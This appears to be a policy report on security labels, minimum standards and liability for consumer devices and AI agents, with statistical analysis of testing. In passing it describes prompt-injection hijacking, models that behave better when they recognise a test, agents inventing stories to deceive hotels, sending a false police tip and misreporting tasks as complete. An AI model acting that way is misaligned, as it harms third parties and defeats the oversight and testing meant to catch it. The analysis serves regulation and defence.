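In theory, labels also expose the makers that don't use them. Suppose cameras' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and shoppers would pay $10 extra per point if they could see the score. Without labels, shoppers assume every camera has the average score of 1 and pay $10 extra for any of them. If a label showing the true score is free, every maker whose camera scores above 1 will use it. The remaining cameras then average 0.5, so shoppers pay only $5 extra for them, and makers whose cameras score above 0.5 want the label too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst camera has no label.

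If the label costs $2 per camera, unravelling stops sooner. A maker with score *x* gets 10*x* − 2 with the label. Without it, if every maker scoring above *x* has the label, the maker gets the price of an average unlabelled camera, 10 × *x*/2. The two are equal at *x* = 0.4, so the worst fifth of makers go without it. This assumes shoppers take a missing label as a sign of worse security. If they still treat unlabelled cameras as average, only makers scoring above 1.2 gain from the label, and 60% go without it.

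Labels alone can't correct external costs, because buyers mostly pay for protection that benefits them. In the earlier formula, a perfect label would make the maker bear all the harm to its customers, through lost sales, but no more of the harm to strangers than it already does. If a camera's owner suffers 10% of the harm, the label raises the maker's share *λ* from about 0.05 to 0.12. The maker in the numerical example spends nothing until its share reaches one fifth, so the label would not change its spending.

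For an agent whose user suffers 70% of the harm, *λ* rises from about 0.22 to 0.71, and the maker's spending per subscriber rises from 15 cents to $2.52, not far below the $3.22 that is best for society. Labels could therefore do more for agents than for cameras, as long as the same protections cover users and strangers. If the protections differ, a label gives the maker a reason to protect only the user.

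### Choices between imaginary devices

Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, recruited 3,000 British adults and excluded 82 who failed attention checks. Each participant made ten imaginary shopping decisions for each of two products, which came from a list of four (a security camera, a television, a thermostat and a wearable device). Each time, they could pick one of three versions or none. The versions differed in price (by up to 40%) and in whether they had premium functions or a security label.

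The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of seven labels. Three were grades on a coloured scale from A to G, and one was a seal of approval. The other three gave information about internet connection, how long security updates would last, and whether the maker shared data with third parties. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a device, averaged over the four products.

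| Feature | Odds of choosing the device multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Premium functions | 11.8 |
| Information label, good features and a security icon | 5.46 |
| Information label, good features | 5.21 |
| Grade A | 3.56 |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 |
| Grade D | 2.22 |
| Information label, poor features | 2.09 |
| Grade G | 0.84 |

Participants' choices also imply how much they would pay. For a camera with a base price of about £100, premium functions were worth another £48. The two information labels with good features were worth about as much as premium functions, except on televisions. The other labels, apart from grade G, were worth 40% as much as premium functions on average, or about £19 for a camera. If shoppers actually paid that, a maker selling only a thousand cameras a year could almost cover the two basic disclosure duties, which would cost it £20 a camera.

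Some results suggest that participants responded to the presence of a label as much as to its content. A device whose label disclosed a shorter support period and data sharing still had twice an unlabelled device's odds of being chosen, and so did a device graded D. One reason may be that each participant saw only one version of the label, so nobody had to choose between a D and an A.

Real shoppers would probably respond less to the label than the participants did. The researchers explained the label to participants beforehand and tested whether they understood it, whereas a shopper may never notice it. Participants also spent no money. Johnson and colleagues warned them that people tend to overstate what they would pay in such studies, but the warning may not have removed the bias.

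The labels created little false confidence. Even participants who saw grade A put the chance that such a device could be hacked at 43% on average, compared with 63% for grade G. The labels' effect didn't vary consistently with age, gender or security habits.

### Choices that seemed to involve real money

Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to reduce this bias by making participants believe that they could buy the product. They promised 180 Americans a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 smart speaker or smoke detector, then asked them to make a series of choices between coupons. One choice might be between $35 off a device that would get no security updates and $20 off the same device with automatic updates. Anyone who took the smaller coupon was giving up $15 for the updates. Participants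 knew that the researchers would pick one of their choices at random and give them that coupon, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

The device didn't exist, so nobody bought anything. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and paid everyone a $10 bonus instead. The experiment still simulated purchases better than an ordinary survey does.

In the first phase, 130 participants valued individual improvements. The researchers estimated each value relative to that of stopping the company from using customers' data for personalisation, for which people would pay almost nothing. Moving from no updates to automatic ones was worth $12.26 more than this baseline (confidence interval $7.47 to $17.04), and requiring a password where there had been no access control was worth $12.74 more. These are large sums for a $60 product, although the study included only people who were at least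 moderately interested in buying both devices.

Buyers didn't always want what would make them safest. Participants placed no measurable value on adding a second login step to a password, mainly because they found it inconvenient, even though they tended to agree that it reduced the risk. A maker who responds to such preferences would improve data storage before login security. Some terms also confused participants. Sixty percent of their definitions of "no access control" were wrong, often because they thought it meant the manufacturer had no control over the device. People who understood the terms were willing to pay about $4 more for improvements.

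In the second phase, 50 participants compared whole labels. They would pay significantly more for a device with no security information than for one whose label revealed risky practices. Their comments suggest this was because they assumed that a device without information was much like others on the market. In the camera example, the same assumption keeps 60% of makers from using the label.

The two experiments tested labels of different severity, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a poor label is better than none. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, mediocre products with a grade D or the weaker information label did better than unlabelled ones. Products with a grade G did slightly worse, as did those with the risky label in the American study. If shoppers behaved the same way in shops, makers of mediocre products would join a voluntary scheme and makers of the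 worst products would stay out. Emami-Naeini recommends a compulsory label for this reason in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023).

Sales data are closer to what policymakers need. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) studied device sales and found higher sales linked to security and privacy information, but it couldn't establish the cause. Makers who advertise security may also have better products, bigger advertising budgets or better-known names. A shop could test whether a label increases sales by showing it to a random half of its online visitors and comparing what each group bought.

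There is even less evidence on whether labels change what makers build. The design of a label should matter, because a pass mark gives makers no reason to exceed the pass level, while a graded label rewards them for reaching each higher grade. But graded labels only help if shoppers can use them. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that its 500 participants at first expected the most detailed labels to be the most useful, but moved towards simpler ones after comparing products.

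### National schemes

Several governments have introduced labels, which differ in what they certify and who checks it.

| Country | Start | Levels | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2019 | One | Outside inspectors |
| Singapore | 2020 | Four | Mainly the maker at the lower two levels, laboratories at the upper two |
| Germany | 2022 | One | The maker, with a review of its statement by the government |
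| Japan | 2025 | Four | The maker at the lower two levels, outside evaluators at the upper two |

The first level of Singapore's labelling scheme covers basics such as unique passwords and software updates. The second adds secure development, the third adds a laboratory check for known flaws, and the fourth adds attempts by testers to break in. The scheme is voluntary for most products, and makers can use the levels to compete, but since April 2021 home Wi-Fi routers have been legally required to reach at least the first level. Improvements in the cheapest routers would therefore show the effect of the legal minimum rather than of shoppers reading labels.

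By late 2022, Singapore had labelled about 200 products. This shows that some makers wanted the label, but not whether they improved their products to get it, since companies whose products already meet the standard have the most to gain from applying.

Singapore also has mutual recognition agreements with Finland and Germany, so makers don't have to repeat the whole process in each country. It treats the Finnish label as equivalent to its third level and the German one as equivalent to its second. The difference reflects Finland's outside checks. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) announced in November that the Commission was joining a group that includes all four countries, Britain and South Korea, but not the United States. The members plan to set up a forum for cooperation.

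### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The Biden administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023. Officials have compared it to Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient appliances. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Supporting statement* (2024), the agency adopted the rules on March 14, 2024 and chose a single mark for all products that pass. Shoppers will be able to scan a QR code for more information, such as how long security support will last. The program launched in January 2025, according to MeriTalk.

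The launch didn't put labels on products. The FCC had chosen outside organisations to award the mark, led by the testing company UL Solutions. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* reports that the program stopped in June 2025 because the FCC was concerned about UL Solutions' joint venture with a Chinese firm. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025. On April 13, 2026, the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit that certifies connected devices.

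On October 27, 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how the Cyber Trust Mark should work. Its staff want makers to renew their certification every three years and to meet any requirements added since they were last certified. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of interested parties had recommended five years, to reduce the burden on makers. FCC staff replied that five years could leave consumers with "outdated cybersecurity protections". The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and children's products, and ways to discourage counterfeit labels. Comments are due by December 23.

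No product with the Cyber Trust Mark appears to be on sale as of early December 2026, more than three years after the mark was announced, so nobody can yet measure its effect on sales. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that the security requirements, the tests and the public register are not yet settled. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, aims to get labels onto products in 2027.

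Makers may also hesitate to join. The FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits, so a company whose labelled camera gets hacked could face claims that the label misled buyers. That risk discourages false statements, but it may also discourage careful companies from making true ones. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that the government won't fund ioXt's work and that the organisations awarding the mark will share the costs, which they will presumably recover from makers.

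A software agent can't get the mark, because the rules require a device that emits radio signals and has a sensor or moving part. An AI teddy bear with Wi-Fi could qualify, but the rules don't cover third-party components beyond the manufacturer's control, which may well include an AI model rented from another company. If so, the bear could carry the mark even if its chatbot told a child where to find knives.

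### What a label for agents could truthfully say

People choosing AI products already look for signs of safety, but some of those signs, such as popularity, are poor. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 American users. Security and privacy information rarely affected which product they first adopted, partly because they found it incomplete or didn't believe it. Popularity was the main factor for 14 users, ten of whom took it as a sign of better protection.

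One participant felt safe with very large products because, if something went wrong, "everybody else will have a problem, too". A flaw in a widely used product might be fixed sooner, but it can also make many agents fail on the same day. Popularity would have been a bad guide to the security of OpenClaw, which spread quickly while thousands of installations were open to strangers.

Participants in Cao and colleagues' study wanted independent evaluations and information they could call up when they needed it. The study is too small to show how common these wishes are, and it covered generative AI in general, not only agents. It does suggest that people would believe a label only if it came from someone other than the maker. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users wrongly thought OpenAI was responsible for privacy in chatbots that others had built on its models. A label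 for an agent should therefore name both the agent maker and the model provider, and state what each is responsible for.

The statements on such a label would differ greatly in how well anyone could verify them.

| Possible statement | Could it be true? |
|---|---|
| "Asks before every payment unless you turn this off" | Yes, if the wrapper enforces it |
| "Runs on this version of this model" | Yes, until the maker switches |
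| "Replies to reports of security flaws within seven days" | Yes, if someone checks the replies |
| "13 of 1,000 hijacking attempts succeeded in tests on December 1" | Yes, but new attacks may work better |
| "Safe from prompt injection" | No test can establish this |

Even an accurate test result could mislead buyers. In the public hijacking contest, 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. A label could present this as "resists 98.7% of attacks", which sounds very safe. But an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. That figure isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and most attackers are less skilled than the contestants. Most buyers would learn more from a plain statement about spending limits or approval at checkout.

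Certificates for AI already exist, but they are mainly for business customers. A person choosing a $20 assistant is unlikely to have heard of ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages its AI work, so a certified company can still sell an agent that follows instructions from a malicious web page. AIUC-1, a private standard from 2025, is closer to a label for agents because it involves testing the product, with new technical tests at least every three months.

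### When the agent changes after the sale

A security label on an AI agent can outlast the behaviour it certified. The agent may behave differently next week because its maker has rewritten its instructions or switched models, or because its user has added a tool or turned off requests for permission. By contrast, a camera that leaves the factory with its own password will still have it in five years.

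Some model changes make an agent safer. Gemini 3 Pro resisted hijacking much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an agent updated from 2.5 to 3 would have been safer than its old test result suggested. But a maker with thin margins could pass the test with a well-protected model, advertise the mark and then switch to a cheaper model, which camera makers can't do with cameras they have already sold.

Renewing the mark every three years would hardly limit this, because an agent updated every two weeks would change 78 times between renewals. The mark could instead apply to a particular combination of model, wrapper and default settings, and lapse when the maker changed any of them. This would keep the mark accurate, but it would be expensive.

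Suppose a full test costs $20,000, and a maker has 10,000 subscribers who each bring in $3 a month after costs. The maker earns $360,000 a year, so one test a year would take less than 6% of its earnings. Testing every fortnightly update would cost $520,000 a year, which is more than it earns. A company with a million such subscribers would spend only about 1.4% of its earnings on the same tests. The strictest labels would therefore suit large companies best, and small makers of cheap agents would probably go without them.

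A cheaper arrangement would reserve full tests for important changes, such as a new model, and use automatic checks for the rest. Someone other than the maker would have to decide what counts as important, because the maker saves money by calling every change minor. Unannounced checks of products on sale would also make it riskier for makers to switch models in secret.

Software labels have an advantage over stickers on boxes because they can change after the sale. An agent can display its certification status and check it against a public register each time it starts. If the certifier withdraws the mark, the agent can stop displaying it the same day, even for people who bought the agent months earlier. The agent could also show a warning when users turn off a protection that the certification depends on.

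This works best when the maker runs the agent on its own servers, where a certifier can require records of every update. For a self-hosted agent like OpenClaw, a certifier could test one release with its default settings, but the result would apply only to owners who kept those settings. Anyone could also change the open-source code and have the agent still show the mark, so a visitor or business partner dealing with the agent would have no good reason to trust the mark.

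## What could a minimum standard for AI agents require and test?

Most security rules for connected devices can be adapted to AI agents, as long as they apply to the ordinary software around the model rather than to the model itself. An inspector can check whether an agent requires a login, stops on command or asks before it pays. But no inspection can establish that the model will never deceive a hotel or obey an instruction hidden in a web page. Testers can only estimate how often it does either, and estimating the rate of rare events takes a very large number of tests.

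### The device rules and their counterparts

The first three device rules in this table are legal duties in Britain, and the next two come from the European device standard, EN 303 645. The last two safeguards have no device equivalent, because an owner can unplug a camera and a camera doesn't spend money.

| Device rule | Counterpart for agents | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No shared default passwords | A login for the agent's controls, and narrow permissions by default | Try to connect as a stranger, then request forbidden actions |
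| Contact for reporting flaws | The same, open to anyone the agent has harmed | Send a report and time the reply |
| Stated support period | Separate end dates for the wrapper, model and safeguards | Read the dates, and check later that updates arrive |
| Secure updates | Signed updates for the wrapper, add-ons and model files | Offer the agent an altered update |
| Usage records | A log of each action and what led to it | Reconstruct a task from the log alone |
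| None | A stop control that works from any of the user's devices | Stop a long task and time the last action |
| None | Confirmation before irreversible acts | Attempt a payment and a deletion |

A compulsory login would have kept strangers out of exposed OpenClaw control panels, much as unique passwords keep them out of cameras. Narrow permissions limit the damage when something else goes wrong. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that only summarises emails needs to read the inbox, so its connection to the account should not let it send or delete anything. They add that telling the model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction.

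An inspector can test such limits by replacing the model with a simple program that requests every action the agent should be unable to take, then checking whether the wrapper carries any of them out. An agent with 40 tools might need a few hundred requests. The test could still miss ordinary software bugs, but its result doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is, and it remains valid if the maker changes the model but not the wrapper.

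Choosing the right permissions is harder for an agent than for a camera, whose maker knows exactly what it has to do. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company's access system treated every user as an employee with a defined job, so the agents ended up with far more permissions than any of their tasks required. Even necessary permissions can lead to harm. The agent booking the Lisbon trip must be able to pay a hotel, so a hidden instruction could make it send up to the $900 limit to the wrong one.

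A rule on irreversible acts would need a short, concrete list of the acts it covers, such as payments, public posts, messages to new recipients and deletions without a backup. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the user's answer. The agent could then keep comparing flights while it waits for approval to book a hotel. But users often approve dangerous requests, as the Claude Code experiment found, so the rule could let makers provide a way to undo an act instead of asking for approval. If deleted messages stay in a bin for 30 days, an inattentive user can still get them back.

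Anthropic told NIST that it offers configurable tool permissions and builds its models to pause before high-impact actions. An inspector can check the permissions directly, but testers can only estimate how reliably the models pause, because pausing is a trained tendency.

A stop control also has to work through the wrapper, since typing "stop" to the model didn't save Summer Yue's messages. A reliable control would cut off the agent's tools and cancel its logins, whatever the model was writing. It would also cancel the agent's scheduled tasks and stop any other agents it had started. A standard could require all outgoing actions to end within, say, five seconds.

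Logs are easy to require, but they can be useless. In the case Guda and colleagues describe, an internal audit found records of the agents' tool use that nobody could connect to particular decisions. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents that reported tasks as complete when they weren't. The wrapper should therefore write the log. An inspector could pick ten tasks and try to work out from the log which pages the agent read before each payment and whether the user approved it. A detailed log also contains the user's messages and purchases, so the maker has to protect it from theft.

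A small maker can't easily promise a support period for the whole agent, because the model provider may retire the model before that period ends. Separate support dates for the model and the rest of the agent would show buyers what each company has promised. When support ends, a maker that runs the agent on its own servers can switch it off. A downloaded agent, like an unsupported camera, may stay in use for years.

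Signing lets an agent verify that an update came from its maker. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack on Cline, in which the malicious package arrived in an official update. A genuine update can also make an agent worse. A camera update usually changes a few functions, but a new model can change how the agent behaves in every task.

### Reporting flaws in agents

A researcher who finds a flaw in a camera can usually describe steps that reproduce it every time, but an attack on an agent may work only three times in 100. If the maker tries that attack 20 times, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that every attempt will fail, and the maker may dismiss the researcher's report. A useful report would therefore give the number of attempts and successes, the versions of the model and wrapper, the settings, and the tools the agent could use.

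Confirming a repair takes even more attempts. If the attack fails 100 times in a row after the repair, the maker can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%, which was the rate before the repair. Showing that the repair cut the rate tenfold takes about 1,000 failures in a row.

It is also unclear who should receive the report, because the weakness may be in the wrapper, the model or a third-party tool. The public hijacking contest showed that an attack that works on one model often works on others. A report to one agent maker could therefore leave many other products exposed unless someone passes it on to the other model providers.

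Researchers who find a flaw in a device often give its maker a deadline to fix it before they publish. This practice is riskier with prompt injection, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls "a currently unsolved weakness". A maker may be able to block the published wording of an attack but not a close variation. Limiting what a hijacked agent can do would often be a better fix.

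Ordinary disclosure policies deal with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they may not cover misaligned behaviour. No attacker was involved, for example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) addresses such cases; "super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. It lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They include shutting the activity down, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

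A consumer standard could extend this by requiring makers to accept reports from people who don't use the product. A hotel that receives an invented story about a bereavement can't complain to the maker unless it knows that an agent wrote the message and whose agent it was. NIST is working on how to identify agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared in October as the second article in NIST's series on the subject. If a message carried a verifiable identity, the hotel could trace it to the maker. More of the harm to strangers would then reach the maker, which would raise *λ*.

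### Why passwords are easier to test

Giving each device a unique password blocks attacks that rely on a short list of common logins. A random password of eight letters and digits has about 218 trillion possible values, and Mirai tried only ten logins on each device it found. Breaking into one camera also doesn't help the attacker guess the next one's password. An inspector can check a few units in minutes and learn about the rest, because the factory sets them all up the same way.

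An attacker can practise in private until a hidden instruction hijacks one agent, then reuse that instruction on others with the same model. The same agent may follow the instruction on one attempt and not on the next, so a test produces a failure rate, and the standard has to specify how low that rate must be.

### Counting rare failures

Suppose a million agents each do 50 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 ends in a serious failure, such as a payment to a thief. That makes 50 million tasks and 500 serious failures a day. The average user would have one about every five and a half years, so most would think the agent was safe.

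If failures are independent and have probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that an agent failing at rate *p* would manage it at most 5% of the time. This gives

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 100,000, it means about 300,000 tasks without a single serious failure.

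At 50 cents a task, the model fees would come to $150,000, about 42% of the yearly earnings of the maker with 10,000 subscribers in the earlier example. At $5 a task, they would be $1.5 million. Someone would also have to judge the results, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but if it missed half the failures, a test that found no failures would show only that the failure rate was below one in 50,000.

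The test would also reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in 200,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass 90% of the time, an agent could fail no more than about once in 2.8 million tasks. Allowing one failure would reject fewer good agents, but the test would then need about 474,000 tasks. Unlimited retakes would make the test too easy to pass. An agent exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so its maker would have about an even chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts.

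Testers can't save money by running the same few tasks over and over, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose they run each of 3,000 tasks 100 times, and the results for the same task have a correlation of 0.1. The 100 runs of each task then provide about as much information as single runs of nine different tasks, so all 300,000 runs provide about as much as single runs of roughly 27,500 different tasks.

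Ordinary use produces evidence much faster. A million agents complete 300,000 tasks in under nine minutes. A maker could first release each new version to 1% of its users, whose 10,000 agents would do 500,000 tasks in a day. At the permitted rate, about five would end in serious failure. But this would put those users at risk, and the maker would learn nothing from failures that nobody noticed, such as the theft of a passport scan.

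### Attackers, updates and models that recognise a test

Even 300,000 clean results are weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks, because attackers don't choose their wording at random. Suppose an agent resists every hidden instruction except one phrasing in 100,000. Random testing could easily miss that phrasing, but an attacker who found it would put it on every page they controlled. If those pages turned up in one task in 1,000 and the phrasing worked half the time, there would be 25,000 hijackings a day across the million agents.

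The result of an attack test is more informative if it includes details such as how many hours skilled testers spent and how much they knew about the agent. An agent that withstood weeks of new attacks is probably more secure than one that withstood an afternoon of old ones. Test results also become outdated as attackers learn.

An update weakens the evidence from earlier tests even if attackers learn nothing new, because those tests were run on the old version. Repeating the 300,000-task test every two weeks would cost $3.9 million a year in model fees at 50 cents a task. A maker could instead rerun the attacks and tasks that caused trouble before, which would catch old problems that return but few new ones.

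An agent can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues note that it may build up memories that gradually alter its behaviour, or find uses for its tools that the maker never expected. They recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour moves too far from what the maker tested. In January, ETSI (2026), the European standards body behind the device standard, published a method for automated, continuing checks of AI systems, on the grounds that one-off audits "are no longer sufficient". Such checks can quickly detect a widened permission, but they still need a great many tasks to detect a small rise in a rare failure.

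Larger samples don't help if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the test tasks and never fails on those. Only the other 30,000 provide evidence about ordinary use, so a clean result shows that the serious failure rate is below one in 10,000, which still allows up to 5,000 serious failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the result provides no such evidence.

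Models consider whether a situation is real. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, the models kept writing that the internet was simulated when it was real. Testers can make tests more realistic by using records of real tasks, with private details removed. They can also compare test results with a random sample of logs from ordinary use.

### How specific the standards are

The main European standard for AI security has followed the same route as the device rules. The British government published a code of practice on AI cyber security in 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the standard builds on this code and on guidelines from British and American security agencies. In April, ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification with 13 principles, divided into 72 that organisations can track. In December the specification became a full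 European standard, EN 304 223, published as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

| Subject | What EN 304 223 says |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Required to be no wider than the system needs |
| Policy for reporting flaws | Required, and must be public |
| Security updates | Required "where possible", with no minimum period |
| Logs of system and user actions | Required, with no set format or retention time |
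| New security tests after a major update | Recommended |
| Independent security testers | Recommended |
| Features that allow human oversight | Recommended |
| Stop control, confirmation before irreversible acts | No specific provision |

Some of the standard's requirements are too broad to test. Developers must ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard gives no figure for the number of attacks or the success rate. No maker can fully meet that requirement if prompt injection has no complete fix. The standard partly allows for this elsewhere by requiring developers to tell the companies running the system about threats they can't resolve. Those companies must then tell users.

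Another provision requires companies that run AI systems to choose their protections by considering, among other things, the cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A company could follow this provision and still ignore risks to strangers, so it conflicts with the economic reason for a minimum standard.

The device standard also has a detailed companion document for testing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* cites the German security agency's view that this document makes test results comparable. According to techUK, the equivalent for EN 304 223 was still in development in January 2026. Another planned document will apply EN 304 223 to generative AI, but ETSI lists its main subjects as deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright. These concern a model's output more than an agent's actions, such as using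 a payment card.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18282 to support the EU's AI Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include agents that screen job applicants but probably not travel assistants. Makers of other systems can use it too.

The draft defines prompt injection and has sections on attackers' knowledge, when to repeat tests and criteria for accepting the results. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging protections, but a company can use alternative measures if suitable techniques aren't reasonably attainable and it justifies its choice. That flexibility makes sense while the techniques are immature, but it also makes it harder for an inspector to fail a company. The public comment period run by DIN, the German standards body, ended on July 15, according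 to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC gave January 12, 2027 as the publication date.

Separate guidance covers the dangers specific to agents. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released a top ten for agentic applications. Nannini and colleagues report that misuse of tools and excessive privileges are the most frequently reported category of threat, and that OWASP wants controls outside the model, where the agent acts. The list came too late for the drafting cycle of prEN 18282, and the January 2026 working documents didn't include its findings.

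In the United States, NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, have mostly gathered views and developed guidance. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found widespread agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that, in most of the filings it summarised, respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a separate regime for agents. On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments due by December 18. Shared terms will help testers compare results, but they don't set the requirements a small maker's agent must meet to pass.

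A maker also has to reconcile the documents. Nannini and colleagues found no published guide to how EN 304 223, prEN 18282 and the international guidance on AI security correspond. A large company can pay specialists to work this out, but a two-person company would benefit more from a page of concrete rules.

### Starting with rules that an inspector can check

Concrete limits reduce harm even when nobody knows how often an agent fails. If all 500 daily failures in the example were mistaken payments, a $900 limit per task would cap losses at $450,000 a day, and a $50 limit would cap them at $25,000. Testing such a limit also costs far less than estimating a failure rate, which matters most to makers with thin margins.

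This approach has support in the industry. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all considered protections inside the model insufficient and wanted at least one deterministic safeguard, one that always gives the same result in the same situation. Some of these companies sell security products, but the hijacking contest supports their view, since attackers hijacked every model at least some of the time.

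Concrete rules are also easier to enforce. A regulator can prove that a camera has a shared password, but it would be much harder to prove that a model is too likely to deceive people, especially if the maker's experts had run different tests.

But an agent could pass all these inspections and still be badly misaligned. The agent that invents a bereavement to get a hotel discount has a login, stays within its spending limit, asks the user to approve the booking and records everything in its log. The draft of prEN 18282 has the same gap, because it addresses attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system, and nobody has altered this agent.

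Inspecting the wrapper can't reveal such a tendency, which comes mainly from the model's training. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may learn to evade human oversight if its training rewarded this, and may then do so even when its instructions forbid it. External limits would stop some of the resulting actions, but not a lie in an email that the agent had permission to send.

Certifying agents one at a time can also miss harm that arises when they interact. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, argues that a system of "individually-compliant agents" can still behave harmfully. For example, 100,000 shopping agents might each be allowed to place one refundable hold on a hotel room. If they all reacted to the same rumour about a festival, they could reserve every hotel room in the city without breaking a rule.

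A certificate that covered only the wrapper could even reward makers for cutting costs on the model, since they could keep the certificate after switching to a cheaper model that lied more often. Calling the certificate "secure settings" instead of "safe agent" would reduce the confusion but wouldn't give makers a reason to choose a better model.

A minimum standard could partly address this problem by testing for common misbehaviour, which is much cheaper than testing for rare failures. If a model does something harmful in 30% of suitable situations, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of revealing it. Testers could, for example, give an agent 300 different bookings in which lying to the hotel would save money. At 50 cents each, the model fees would be $150. If the agent never lied, testers could be 95% confident that it would lie in fewer than 1% of such situations, provided it hadn't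 recognised the test.

The testers would have to keep the tasks secret and change them regularly, or makers could train their agents to pass. They would also need to test for behaviour that nearly everyone considers wrong, such as inventing facts to deceive a third party or hiding a mistake from the user. It is harder to set a pass mark for whether an agent respects other people's interests more broadly. Nannini and colleagues find that validated tests of agents' behaviour barely exist, so passing would show little about rare or subtle failures. But an agent that lied to 20 of the 300 hotels would fail, however good its permissions and logs were.

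## Who should be responsible, and whom do existing laws reach?

A minimum standard for AI agents has to apply to someone, and the parts of an agent usually come from several companies. Suppose a four-person company has 10,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month for an AI travel agent, which runs on a model rented from another company. An instruction hidden in a web page makes one subscriber's agent email a malicious file to a woman who owns a guesthouse. She opens the file, and it wipes her laptop. Recovering her family photographs costs $600, and she loses $9,000 in cancelled stays because her booking records are gone.

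The attacker is most to blame, but the victim will probably never find out who it was. She never accepted the agent's terms of service, so they can't limit her claim, but she also has no contract to sue under. Who has to pay her depends on where she lives.

| Her home | Photographs, $600 | Cancelled bookings, $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | The agent maker, perhaps with the model provider, even if neither was careless | Anyone she can prove was at fault |
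| Manchester | Anyone she can prove was careless | Probably nobody |
| Chicago | The maker or provider, if she proves carelessness or an unsafe design | Probably nobody |

### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives the owner her best claim. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product even when the maker runs it on its own servers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the directive will make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The owner must show that the agent was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless. If she does, the company must pay even though an attacker exploited the defect.

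A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent could well fail that test if text on a web page can make it send files to strangers. A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is too well known for that defense to work.

The owner could also sue the model provider if the model counts as a defective component. The provider would probably reply that the maker had designed the product badly by letting the agent send attachments to strangers without asking the owner. If a court held both companies liable, she could collect the full amount from either, which matters when one of them has four employees and may be unable to pay.

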